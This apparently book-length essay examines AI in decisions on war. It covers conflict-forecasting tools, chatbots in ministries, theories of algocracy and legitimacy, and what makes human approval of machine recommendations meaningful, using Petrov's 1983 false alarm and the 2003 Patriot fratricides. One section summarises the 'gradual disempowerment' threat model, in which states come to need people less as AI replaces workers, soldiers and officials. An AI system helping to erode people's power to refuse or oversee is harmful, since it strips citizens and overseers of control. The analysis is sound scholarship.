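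Even then, the evidence for the computer's influence would be weak. The rating of 45 dates from 1984, and no public document gives the rating during Able Archer. The alert of Soviet aircraft is well documented, but it could have had other causes, such as the Soviet military doctrine that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise. Fraise (2023) concludes in *Able Archer* that historians need to do more research before they can say how close the exercise came to starting a war. RYaN was also separate from the warning satellites whose false alarm the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983.

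### Forecasting attacks and wars today

Raven Sentry, the American tool for predicting Taliban attacks that Erskine and Miller cite as a precedent, had a much narrower task than RYaN. US officers in Afghanistan and contractors from Silicon Valley began the project in 2019. According to The Economist in July 2024, they trained the tool on records of past attacks and gave it weather reports, news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Some of the patterns it found were mundane, such as more attacks in dry weather above 4 degrees Celsius when the moon was faint. By October 2020, about 70 per cent of the attacks it rated as highly likely took place. Its developers thought it was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. That figure does not count attacks that came without a warning. Raven Sentry also had thousands of earlier attacks to learn from, in a war that had already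 lasted almost twenty years.

Rhombus Power claims that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. This may well be true, but one success is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If a company gives ten different invasions an 80 per cent chance each, about eight should happen. Checking this would require all of the company's forecasts, including those of wars that never happened, and Rhombus has not published a full list.

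Academic forecasters publish their errors. In 2010 Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested two of the best-known statistical models of civil war. They counted a war as predicted if the model gave it at least a 50 per cent chance. One model predicted none of 107 outbreaks and the other predicted three of 46, even on the data used to build them. A lower cut-off catches more wars but produces many more false alarms.

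Better models followed. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars with CIA funding, reported in 2010 that it could distinguish countries heading for serious instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. As with the launcher classifier in the border case, this accuracy is much less useful because the events are rare. Suppose that four of 160 countries are heading for a crisis, and that the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It will identify about three of the four and wrongly flag about 31 others. Such forecasts might help an aid agency choose where to send observers, but they would be a poor basis for mobilising an army.

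The newer systems' correct predictions are mostly that existing violence will continue. ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Recent fighting strongly predicts how much will follow. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". They used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and found that changes in the news gave some warning even where there had been no recent violence. Samuel Bazzi and colleagues used two decades of detailed local data on Colombia and Indonesia. Their models reliably identified places where violence persisted but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

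### Why the start of a war is hard to predict

These studies mostly concern violence within countries, and wars between states are rarer still. The Correlates of War project, a standard data set, counts 95 between 1816 and 2007, or about one every two years. Today's states form more than 18,000 possible pairs, and nearly all of them are at peace in any given year. A model that always predicts peace will therefore be right almost every time, but it is useless because it misses every war. The 95 wars also have little in common. Data on the cavalry wars of the 1860s contain no information about nuclear deterrence, but if developers leave out the old wars, hardly any cases remain.

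An adversary can also change its entire plan once it learns which signs its rival is watching. It can hold military exercises so often that troop movements stop looking unusual, or use an exercise as cover, as the Soviet Union did before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a warning leads a state to reinforce its border and the attacker gives up, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record, and a model trained on that record will assign a lower probability to similar attacks.

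Often only a few people have the most useful information. American intelligence correctly warned of the invasion of Ukraine, but it had evidence of Russian plans as well as pictures of troops. Many European officials saw the same build-up and took it for a bluff. Leaders may also not have decided yet, in which case no model can find their decision in the data, although it may be able to detect that they have the means to act.

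### Language models in ministries

Foreign and defence ministries use language models mostly for office work. The US State Department's chatbot, StateChat, helps diplomats draft, translate and summarise documents. Even in this modest use, a summary can leave out an important doubt, as in the border case.

A few projects are closer to diplomacy. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had developed a chatbot that lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. Such a tool may help an analyst prepare for a meeting, but it draws mostly on what a leader has said and done, so it is likely to be weakest on plans the leader is hiding. In 2020 United Nations mediators held online dialogues with hundreds of people in Yemen and Libya, and software grouped their answers as they came in. The mediators learned what a wider public wanted from a settlement,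 but the software did not negotiate for them. Programs also help enforce sanctions by comparing customers' names with blacklists and looking for ships that switch off their tracking signals, but there is hardly any public evidence that an algorithm has influenced the choice of whom to sanction.

Companies promise much more. In November 2024 Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training for national-security work. Erskine and Miller quote Scale's claim that the model helps "military operators, strategic planners, and decision-makers" to plan operations and understand an adversary's vulnerabilities. Llama's public terms prohibited military use, but Meta made exceptions through partners such as Scale. The same month, Palantir offered Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, promising to help officials make decisions.

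Erskine and Miller see such products as close to what a state would need for AI-supported decisions on war. The promises match that description, but sales material does not show what customers rely on. An advertisement for Defense Llama showed the model answering a question about which bombs would destroy a building with little damage around it, and targeting experts told The Intercept that the answer was worthless. No public record shows that advice from Defense Llama has reached a president or defence minister who was deciding whether to use force. Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises, but those experiments do not show which models leaders consult.

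### What leaders admit to

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, if only "for a second opinion". He asked them what others had done, and whether the government should think the opposite. After criticism in the Swedish press, his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots. The admission is good evidence that a head of government consults language models, since Kristersson had little to gain from making it, but it doesn't show that their answers have changed any decision, let alone a decision about war.

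In March 2025 New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These questions are trivial compared with a war, but such records are rare, and they are the right kind of evidence because they include both his questions and ChatGPT's answers.

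Erskine and Miller worry that people mistake a language model's fluent answer for the result of reasoning and moral reflection, which makes automation bias worse. A "second opinion" from a chatbot therefore carries a risk that one from a rival adviser does not. Unlike a chatbot, an adviser can lose the prime minister's trust or a job for being wrong, and usually knows why the government rejected an idea last year.

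### Did a chatbot write the tariff formula?

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. The US Trade Representative published a formula with Greek letters for how strongly imports respond to prices and how much of a tariff importers pass on. It set the first at 4 and the second at 0.25. Their product is 1, so both drop out and a simple rule remains:

tariff = ½ × (US trade deficit in goods with the country ÷ US imports of goods from it), with a minimum of 10 per cent.

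For the European Union, the deficit was about 236 billion dollars and imports were about 606 billion. The ratio is 39 per cent, and half of that, rounded up, is the announced tariff of 20 per cent.

Within hours, people on social media asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. All four suggested much the same calculation, and many people concluded that the White House had got its policy from one of the chatbots.

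The resemblance is real, but it is only weak evidence that a chatbot was involved. The question already contained the aim of the policy, and dividing the deficit by imports is one of the simplest calculations possible with two trade figures. If a chatbot would propose this rule 80 per cent of the time, and an official in a hurry would do so 40 per cent of the time, the match doubles the odds that a chatbot was involved. Someone who had put the chance at 10 per cent beforehand should then raise it to about 18 per cent.

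The formula may also have come from a person. The Washington Post reported that Trump had picked it himself from several options, and that it resembled a method his adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term. It remained unclear who had proposed it this time. An official may still have asked a chatbot, but proving that would require a log like Kyle's, a draft with its history or a witness who was present. Showing that the chatbot shaped the policy would also require some reason to think that the tariffs would have looked different without it. The public evidence does not establish that an official consulted a chatbot or that a chatbot shaped the policy.

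### The case for better analysis

Human leaders misjudge wars badly on their own. The American and British governments invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that it did not have, and in 2022 Russia's leaders expected Kyiv to fall within days. Supporters of AI in government can reasonably argue that a machine could improve on such judgments by reminding leaders of what they had overlooked, even if it could not predict the future.

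The history of the war scare partly supports this argument, because the Americans also made mistakes. In May and August 1984, the US intelligence community told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. It also found that people had not received information they needed. US agencies knew from double agents that Warsaw Pact spies had changed what they were looking for, but nobody connected this to the official list of warning signs. Many officials could not match secret American military activities with the Soviet moves that might have been reactions to them. Software could help with both tasks, which mostly involve linking databases and comparing dates and don't require guessing what a foreign leader is thinking.

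The Board also recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation and estimate both its probability and the harm if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose an analyst sees a 20 per cent chance that Soviet fear is genuine and an 80 per cent chance that it is propaganda. Suppose also that ignoring real fear would do 100 units of harm and taking propaganda seriously would do 5. Ignoring the fear then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and taking it seriously has an expected harm of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The government should therefore act with caution, even though propaganda is the likelier explanation. A language model could draft the competing explanations in minutes and search the files for evidence against the one analysts favour, but it could not settle how bad a nuclear war would be compared with a diplomatic concession, and the result depends heavily on that judgement.

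This is a better use of algorithms than a single score, because disagreement stays visible. Its weakness is that leaders often have the right information and ignore it. Stalin received many warnings before the German invasion of 1941, and he would probably have ignored more analysis too. The Board concluded that estimates would improve only if policymakers insisted on it. A machine may well help a leader who wants to find the flaws in a war plan, but it can also give a leader who only wants support for the plan that support, probably faster than a human staff would.

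## Algocracy: the idea of rule by algorithm

Algocracy is a form of rule in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, decide or contest. An algocracy can have elections, courts and civil servants, and its software can be very simple. Its officials can formally make every decision while software determines much of what they see and which options they have.

### Aneesh and the rule of code

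The sociologist A. Aneesh arrived at the idea by studying Indian software companies that worked for American corporations. In 1999 and 2000 he interviewed programmers and executives at some 20 firms in the two countries. Managers in the United States could not supervise programmers in India in person. In *Technologically Coded Authority* (2002), he argued that software had taken over much of the managing.

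One of Aneesh's examples is a bank teller who fills in a form on a screen and cannot type an address into the phone number field. The bank could enforce the same rule in other ways. In a bureaucracy, a manual forbids the mistake and a superior reprimands tellers who make it. Under surveillance, tellers take care because the bank may be recording every keystroke. In a market, the bank pays less for a faulty form. A teller can still make the mistake under these three systems and take the consequences, but in an algocracy the program does not accept it. Aneesh calls bureaucracy the rule of office, surveillance the rule of gaze and algocracy the rule of code. His later work adds the comparison with markets, which steer people through prices.

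He concludes that code does not need legitimacy as bureaucracy does. People can disobey a written rule, so it works only if most of them accept it, whereas code leaves them no alternative. This is too strong, because a teller can complain or resign, and customers notice when a form rejects a valid foreign address. But coded rules do make justified exceptions harder. For example, a clerk can overlook a missed deadline when the applicant was in hospital, but only if the software still accepts the application.

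The types also mix in practice. Bax (2025), in *Rise of the algopticon*, argues that newer systems keep the logic of older surveillance while adding prediction and automation. For example, a program could learn from the bank's keystroke log which tellers to restrict.

### Technocracy, cyberocracy and algorithmic regulation

Technocracy is rule by people with expert knowledge. In November 2011 the economist Mario Monti formed an Italian cabinet of professors, bankers and officials, without party politicians. Their claim to govern rested on their expertise, and they could have governed without computers.

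David Ronfeldt proposed the term cyberocracy, meaning rule by way of information, in *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992), an essay published by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)* (Ronfeldt and Varda, 2008) contrasts bureaucrats, who command offices and channels, and technocrats, who command expertise, with "cybercrats", who would also draw information from any source, public or private, and bypass the usual channels. In one example, which comes close to decisions on war, better communications in the White House from the 1960s let presidents and their staff run daily diplomacy themselves, sometimes without the knowledge of the responsible officials. Power moved to the people who received the messages, although no algorithm restricted anyone's choices. Ronfeldt thought that cyberocracies might be democratic, totalitarian or something in between,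 which makes the idea hard to test.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly popularised the idea of algorithmic regulation in 2013. Under it, the law sets a goal, and software measures the results and keeps adjusting the rules to reach it. Some American motorways, for example, have express lanes whose toll rises automatically as traffic slows, to keep the lane moving. This is not algocracy in Aneesh's sense, because drivers who find the toll too high can use the free lanes alongside.

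When a claimant cannot apply for benefits because the online form has no option for her situation, only the term "algocracy" fits. No expert or well-informed insider rules through the form, and no software checks whether it is achieving its purpose.

The philosopher John Danaher uses a wider definition in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He calls a system algocratic if algorithms collect and organise the data on which people typically base decisions, and help to process and communicate that data. These algorithms thereby structure and constrain how people in the system deal with each other, with the data and with the public. The forecasting model in the border case would qualify, although nobody has to obey it. Parts of nearly every modern ministry would too, so algocracy in this sense is a matter of degree. Danaher intends the word to be neutral, and he objects to one particular effect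 of such systems.

### Danaher's argument and its model

The effect that worries Danaher is a loss of legitimacy, the property that a coercive public procedure must have if it is to exercise authority rightfully. A perfectly accurate target list would still lack legitimacy if nobody had the right to order the strikes. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much of the literature on automated decisions for invoking legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Danaher does engage with them. He builds on David Estlund, who examined the case for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. In Danaher's summary, that case has four steps:

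1. There are outcomes, independent of the procedure, by which we ought to judge whether a public decision-making procedure is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when these people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

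Estlund rejects the conclusion. He can grant that some people know better, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule, just as a doctor's knowledge does not give her a right to operate on someone who refuses. The people who live under a procedure must be able to accept its justification in terms they can understand.

Danaher replaces the elite with software. People may favour an algorithm for the same reason that they might favour the wise, because they expect better decisions from it. His own argument is short:

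1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Somebody who judges procedures only by their results will reject the first premise. Danaher answers that such a person might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, so both results and procedures must count. He also says that citizens must be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors a program relies on, though they don't have to follow every detail. Knowing only that a program finds likely tax evaders is not enough.

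Danaher illustrates the second premise, a claim about how the technology develops, with Amazon warehouses in which software puts each item wherever there is room, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything without the software. He expects the same to happen in government because laws protect many programs as trade or state secrets, because machine-learning systems often cannot show why they produced a result, and because programmers add new code to old code until hardly anyone understands the whole.

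This premise is weaker for some decisions than for others. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often match opaque ones when the data are well-structured records. A short list of rules about age and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use. A tax office may therefore be able to choose a model that citizens can read. Armed forces have no simple model that works nearly as well as opaque ones on satellite pictures and intercepted messages.

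### Hidden and opaque procedures

Danaher distinguishes opacity from hiddenness. Hiddenness concerns the covert collection and use of people's data, and the objection to it rests on privacy. Opacity means people cannot understand how a system reaches its results, even if nobody is concealing anything.

The distinction between hidden and opaque also applies to whole procedures. A secret rule that refuses a visa to anyone who has visited a certain country is hidden but easy to understand. A neural network is opaque even if its billions of internal numbers are on a public website. A leak or a court order can end secrecy, but publishing an opaque system does little to make it understandable. The two are still connected, since a company that keeps its program secret also prevents outsiders from working out how it functions.

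### Why Danaher doubts both resistance and accommodation

Resistance would mean blocking and dismantling algocratic systems. Danaher thinks this would be difficult because the devices that supply the data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them. It could also do harm, since an understaffed tax office that gives up its software will miss more evasion. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities from prejudiced officials, although Danaher points out that programmers can build the same prejudices into the code. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) accepts that algocracy has troubling implications for social justice but sees good reasons for governments to use algorithmic decision support.

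Accommodation would mean keeping the systems and finding another way for people to take part. The most obvious way is human review. In 1995 a European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But a reviewer may be unable to understand the system, and if only specialists can, citizens are ruled by experts instead of by algorithms. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* raises a similar problem for two popular ways of explaining algorithms: publishing how they work, and telling people what would have changed the result, such as a slightly lower income. In her view, both leave people in problematic relationships of dependence.

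Danaher also considers drugs or implants that improve thinking, but a modest improvement would not help anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points. Citizens could record officials with their own devices, which would give them more data but no better understanding of the software. Finally, they could rely on personal AI assistants. Danaher compares these to the mixed teams of people and programs that played the best chess at the time. Top players on such teams sometimes did worse because they overruled the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

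He ends by suggesting, without much confidence, that some combination of review and enhancement may be the most viable answer. The assistants have proved the most realistic of his proposals, as anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain an official letter. They may well improve comprehension, but they make citizens dependent on the companies that run them and don't give citizens a vote on the policy behind the letter.

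### Does opacity matter in itself?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. Opacity can make rule illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy need new arguments.

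The first half of this reply is convincing. English juries deliberate in secret and give no reasons for a verdict, yet few people call jury trials illegitimate, because the defendant has heard the evidence, answered it and can appeal. A tax office that used an opaque program but gave everyone it flagged the same protections would be much less objectionable.

The second half of Volkov's argument weakens Danaher's case less than it appears to. A program may have no duty to give reasons, but the ministry that uses it does, and the ministry keeps that duty when it buys software, just as it would if it hired a contractor. Volkov's point would matter most in a state governed by an algorithm with no person or institution responsible for it, and no such state exists.

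### Four cases

In Project Cybersyn, Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to manage nationalised industry by computer. Between 1971 and 1973, the British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team connected factories to Santiago by telex. Software compared the factories' production figures with forecasts and flagged unusual changes. Warnings went to the factory first, and a higher level of management was to step in only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which lorries were still running. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before its operations room went into regular use. Cybersyn was much closer to cyberocracy than to algocracy, since people read the messages and made the decisions. Danaher's worry about participation still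 partly applies, because the historian Eden Medina found that the engineers rarely involved workers in modelling their factories, although Beer had wanted them to.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The scheme assigned her 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those in which she had correctly reported earning nothing, and so wrongly calculated that she owed money. She then had to disprove the debt, often with old payslips. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission,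 an independent public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt fits the definition of algocracy because the program generated claims that people found very hard to contest. Its calculation was easy to understand, though, since it only involved dividing by 26. The harm came from an unlawful method, a reversed burden of proof and officials who kept using the method despite legal advice against it. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against the method, but those decisions were not published. The case supports Volkov's emphasis on rights and shows that an algorithm can be easy to understand and still be illegitimate.

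Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on Albania's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people, so Diella is a minister in name only. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, and the government did not explain what human oversight there would be. Whether Diella is part of an algocracy depends on facts such as whether it scores bids, whether officials can overrule the scores and whether a losing company can learn the reasons. If Diella begins to score bids, whoever sets the criteria will have much of the minister's former power.

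A machine-ranked target list, such as the one that Israeli officers attributed to Lavender, is algocratic by Danaher's definition even if an officer approves every strike. The officer can reject a name, but the ranking determines which names come up first and which never appear. A person on the list cannot contest the score and will probably never learn of it, whereas Robodebt's victims could appeal and eventually get their money back.

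### Does the argument carry over to war?

Danaher explicitly leaves robotic weapons aside. Taken literally, his first premise would make almost all military targeting illegitimate, because no army lets the public help choose its targets, and military staffs kept target lists secret long before they had computers. Citizens take part in a democracy's wars indirectly. They elect a parliament, which pays for the war and may have to authorise it. Committees and courts examine how the armed forces fight it, and historians eventually read the files.

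Secrecy delays this scrutiny, but it can still fail after declassification if the system is opaque. Once the report on RYaN was public, anyone who read it could understand the system's score. Nobody will learn as much from a neural network's declassified internal numbers. The argument therefore applies to secret systems in a weaker form, requiring only that they be understandable to overseers with access to the secrets and to later investigators.

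Danaher's argument is harder to apply to the foreigners whom the weapons hit. If only a state's own citizens have a claim to participate, the argument does not cover the people with the most to lose. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, because it coerces both. Applied to war, that principle would give the enemy's population a say in the attack, and almost every war would violate the principle, with or without algorithms.

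Volkov's emphasis on rights and duties supports a version of the argument that does not depend on citizenship and seems the best one for targeting. Foreign civilians have no vote in the attacker's parliament, but the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on them and obliges the attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. An opaque ranking is a problem if it prevents an officer from checking why a house is on the list, or an investigator from finding out afterwards.

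Danaher's original version applies better to the decision to start a war, because citizens pay for the war, may have to fight in it and can suffer the retaliation. In August 2013 the British government asked the House of Commons to support the principle of military action against Syria over a chemical attack. It published a summary of the intelligence assessment that the regime was highly likely to be responsible, including the reasons for that judgement. Members of Parliament could dispute those reasons, and they defeated the motion by 285 votes to 272. If the main evidence had been a model's estimate, drawn from thousands of inputs, of a 60 per cent chance that the regime was responsible, they could still have voted, but they would have had much less reasoning to dispute.

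### If states need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if every algorithm were easy to understand. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and all of these people can refuse. If AI does more of this work, governments have less reason to keep people content, and people have less power to put pressure on governments. Competition pushes states to replace people anyway. Elections and rights might formally remain but lose their force, even without a coup or an AI system that seeks power.

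In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) similarly argues that a liberal state depends on its own institutions being able to resist from within. If software such as Maven lets a much smaller staff do the same targeting work, far fewer people will be in a position to object to an order.

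States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they need less tax from their citizens but still need soldiers and officials. The evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian.

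Elections can protect people who have little economic or military value. Pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, and governments rarely dare to cut them because pensioners vote. But votes protect people only if officials, judges and soldiers will refuse to help a leader who ignores the result, and Kulveit and colleagues expect their power to refuse to shrink. The example of pensions therefore does not show that elections would keep protecting citizens whose labour was no longer needed.

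The weaker part of their argument, at least for now, is the assumption that states will soon need people much less. Ukraine relies on drones more heavily than almost any other country at war, and in April 2024 it still had to lower the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25.

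## When a human approval counts as a human decision

Governments usually answer worries about military algorithms by promising that a person will approve each use of force. This promise includes a person in the process but doesn't establish what that person can do there. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the software that recommends targets or ranks options. They think it is a mistake to assume that such software preserves human judgement.

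A more demanding test is whether the person could have found out that the machine was wrong and stopped it. The person needs enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, an understanding of how the machine fails, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Each is a matter of degree, and a person in the loop can lack any of them.

### How a person in the loop can fail to decide

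An officer at a targeting headquarters who has an hour to review 200 recommendations can spend 18 seconds on each, close to what one Israeli officer reported for Lavender. The review has to last at least as long as the quickest check that could change the answer. If a new drone picture takes four minutes to arrive, a three-minute review can't catch errors that only the picture would reveal. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement becomes a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

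Other officers have plenty of time but no independent way to check the software's output. Suppose a careful colonel in the border case asks for a second opinion on the three rocket launchers. Another analyst confirms them, but she looked at a picture that the classifier had already labeled, so both reports depend on the classifier. Software can also remove information before anyone sees it. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. If the software has already cut the list to one target, the commander has no alternatives to weigh.

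Field experience does not guarantee that someone understands the system's errors. An artillery officer may recognise launchers better than any programmer and still not know that the classifier is unreliable on wet tarpaulins, or that last week's update lowered its threshold. Knowing when a system fails is much more useful than knowing how often. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know, and training can't cover errors that nobody has measured. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), Anthropic worried that people without the right training would use its models, and one company official's chief concern was that Anthropic had not validated them for compiling target lists.

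Nearly every system has some way to reject a recommendation, but the effect of a rejection depends on what happens to the target afterwards. Suppose a rejected target returns to the queue and goes to another officer. If five officers judge independently, and each would reject a certain bad target 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all five reject it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. At least one officer would therefore approve the target about 83 per cent of the time, even though each had the authority to reject it.

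Even if nobody is reprimanded for refusing, officers may feel pressure to approve targets when commanders compare them by the number they clear. An officer who rejects a real launcher may have to explain the deaths it causes, while one who approves a wrong target can blame the system. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI does not change who is responsible for mistakes but makes people feel less responsible, and so perhaps more willing to use force. Erskine and Miller similarly worry that political leaders may be tempted to blame the machine. Refusals still need some scrutiny, because otherwise an officer could reject everything out of laziness. A fair rule would judge both refusals and approvals by what the officer knew at the time.

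### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. Oko used satellites to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles and sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. The system then reported four more launches and rated the warning as highly reliable. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad.

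Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. His best-known reason, which Arab News repeats, was that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles instead of five. He was also an engineer, knew the system was new, and did not entirely trust it. The operators of the ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, told him they saw nothing.

None of these reasons was conclusive. An attack meant to destroy the Soviet command first might have begun with a handful of missiles. Ground radars cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so in the first minutes they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. Petrov later described his judgement as little better than a fifty-fifty guess. He had to wait some 23 minutes before it was clear that nothing had happened. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that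 lined up with the satellites' orbits.

Petrov had independent information, understood the system's weaknesses, and had just enough time to use both. His authority was much less clear, since most accounts say he broke protocol, which required him to rely on the computer's readings. He also risked punishment. He told the BBC 30 years later that if he had passed the alarm on, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly during the alarm. He made a real decision because he was willing to take a personal risk, and armed forces cannot count on the next duty officer to do the same.

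The case does not prove that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to political leaders, who might also have waited for radar confirmation. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate had always required confirmation from several systems, though Russia had an interest in saying so. American officers also caught false alarms. In November 1979 a training tape made their computers show a massive Soviet attack, but within minutes they checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

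Petrov's one correct guess also does not show how often people are right. Much of the story rests on his own recollections, and an officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack might have died in it and left no account. The case shows that a person with outside knowledge can correct a machine, but it gives no reason to expect the same from someone who has only the machine's output.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

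During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Its speed and descent matched a general profile for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, so a Patriot system classified it as one. The system received no reply identifying the Tornado as friendly, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment was not working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which would have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic.

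The crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was coming for them. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The crew was formally in the loop, but they had almost no time, no second source of information, and training that discouraged doubt.

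On 2 April another Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready and killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18. The officer had made a decision, but probably thought it would only ready the launchers.

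In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures in an organisation that used the automated settings by default. This seems a better explanation than carelessness by the crews. Petrov could wait for more evidence without making his own death more likely, while the crew that shot down the Tornado thought that waiting would kill them. The comparison still favours giving operators a second source of information, because a working link to the wider air picture might have saved the Tornado even within that minute.

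### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an attack is under way during 1 in 10,000 of a warning system's readings. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other readings. Attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, as with the launcher classifier in the border case.

In a million readings there will be 100 attacks, and the system will detect 99 of them. On the other 999,900 occasions it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

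99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

A second sensor with the same error rates and entirely separate causes of error would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only one of the 1,000 false ones. When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore 98 ÷ 99, or about 99 per cent. If the second sensor raises no alarm, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent.

This depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as sunlight on clouds. The two sensors will then agree on about 101 false alarms and 98 real ones, so an alarm from both is about as likely to be false as real.

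| Evidence | Real attacks per million readings | Other occasions per million readings | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One sensor raises an alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both raise an alarm, with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| The first raises an alarm, the second does not | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Both raise an alarm, with one in ten false alarms shared | 98 | 101 | 49% |

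A human reviewer acts as another sensor. An officer who looks only at the first sensor's screen shares all of its errors, so the approval adds almost nothing to the 9 per cent. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was more useful because it did not depend on the satellites being right.

The probability of an attack before the alarm sounds matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. If an attack is under way on 1 in 100 occasions, the same alarm from a single sensor is correct about 91 per cent of the time. A leader who already believes that war is near will therefore trust the alarm much more than one who doesn't, and nobody can measure the true frequency of nuclear attacks. Even a 9 per cent chance of an attack would be far too high to ignore. It would justify calling leaders and checking every other source, but not launching missiles.

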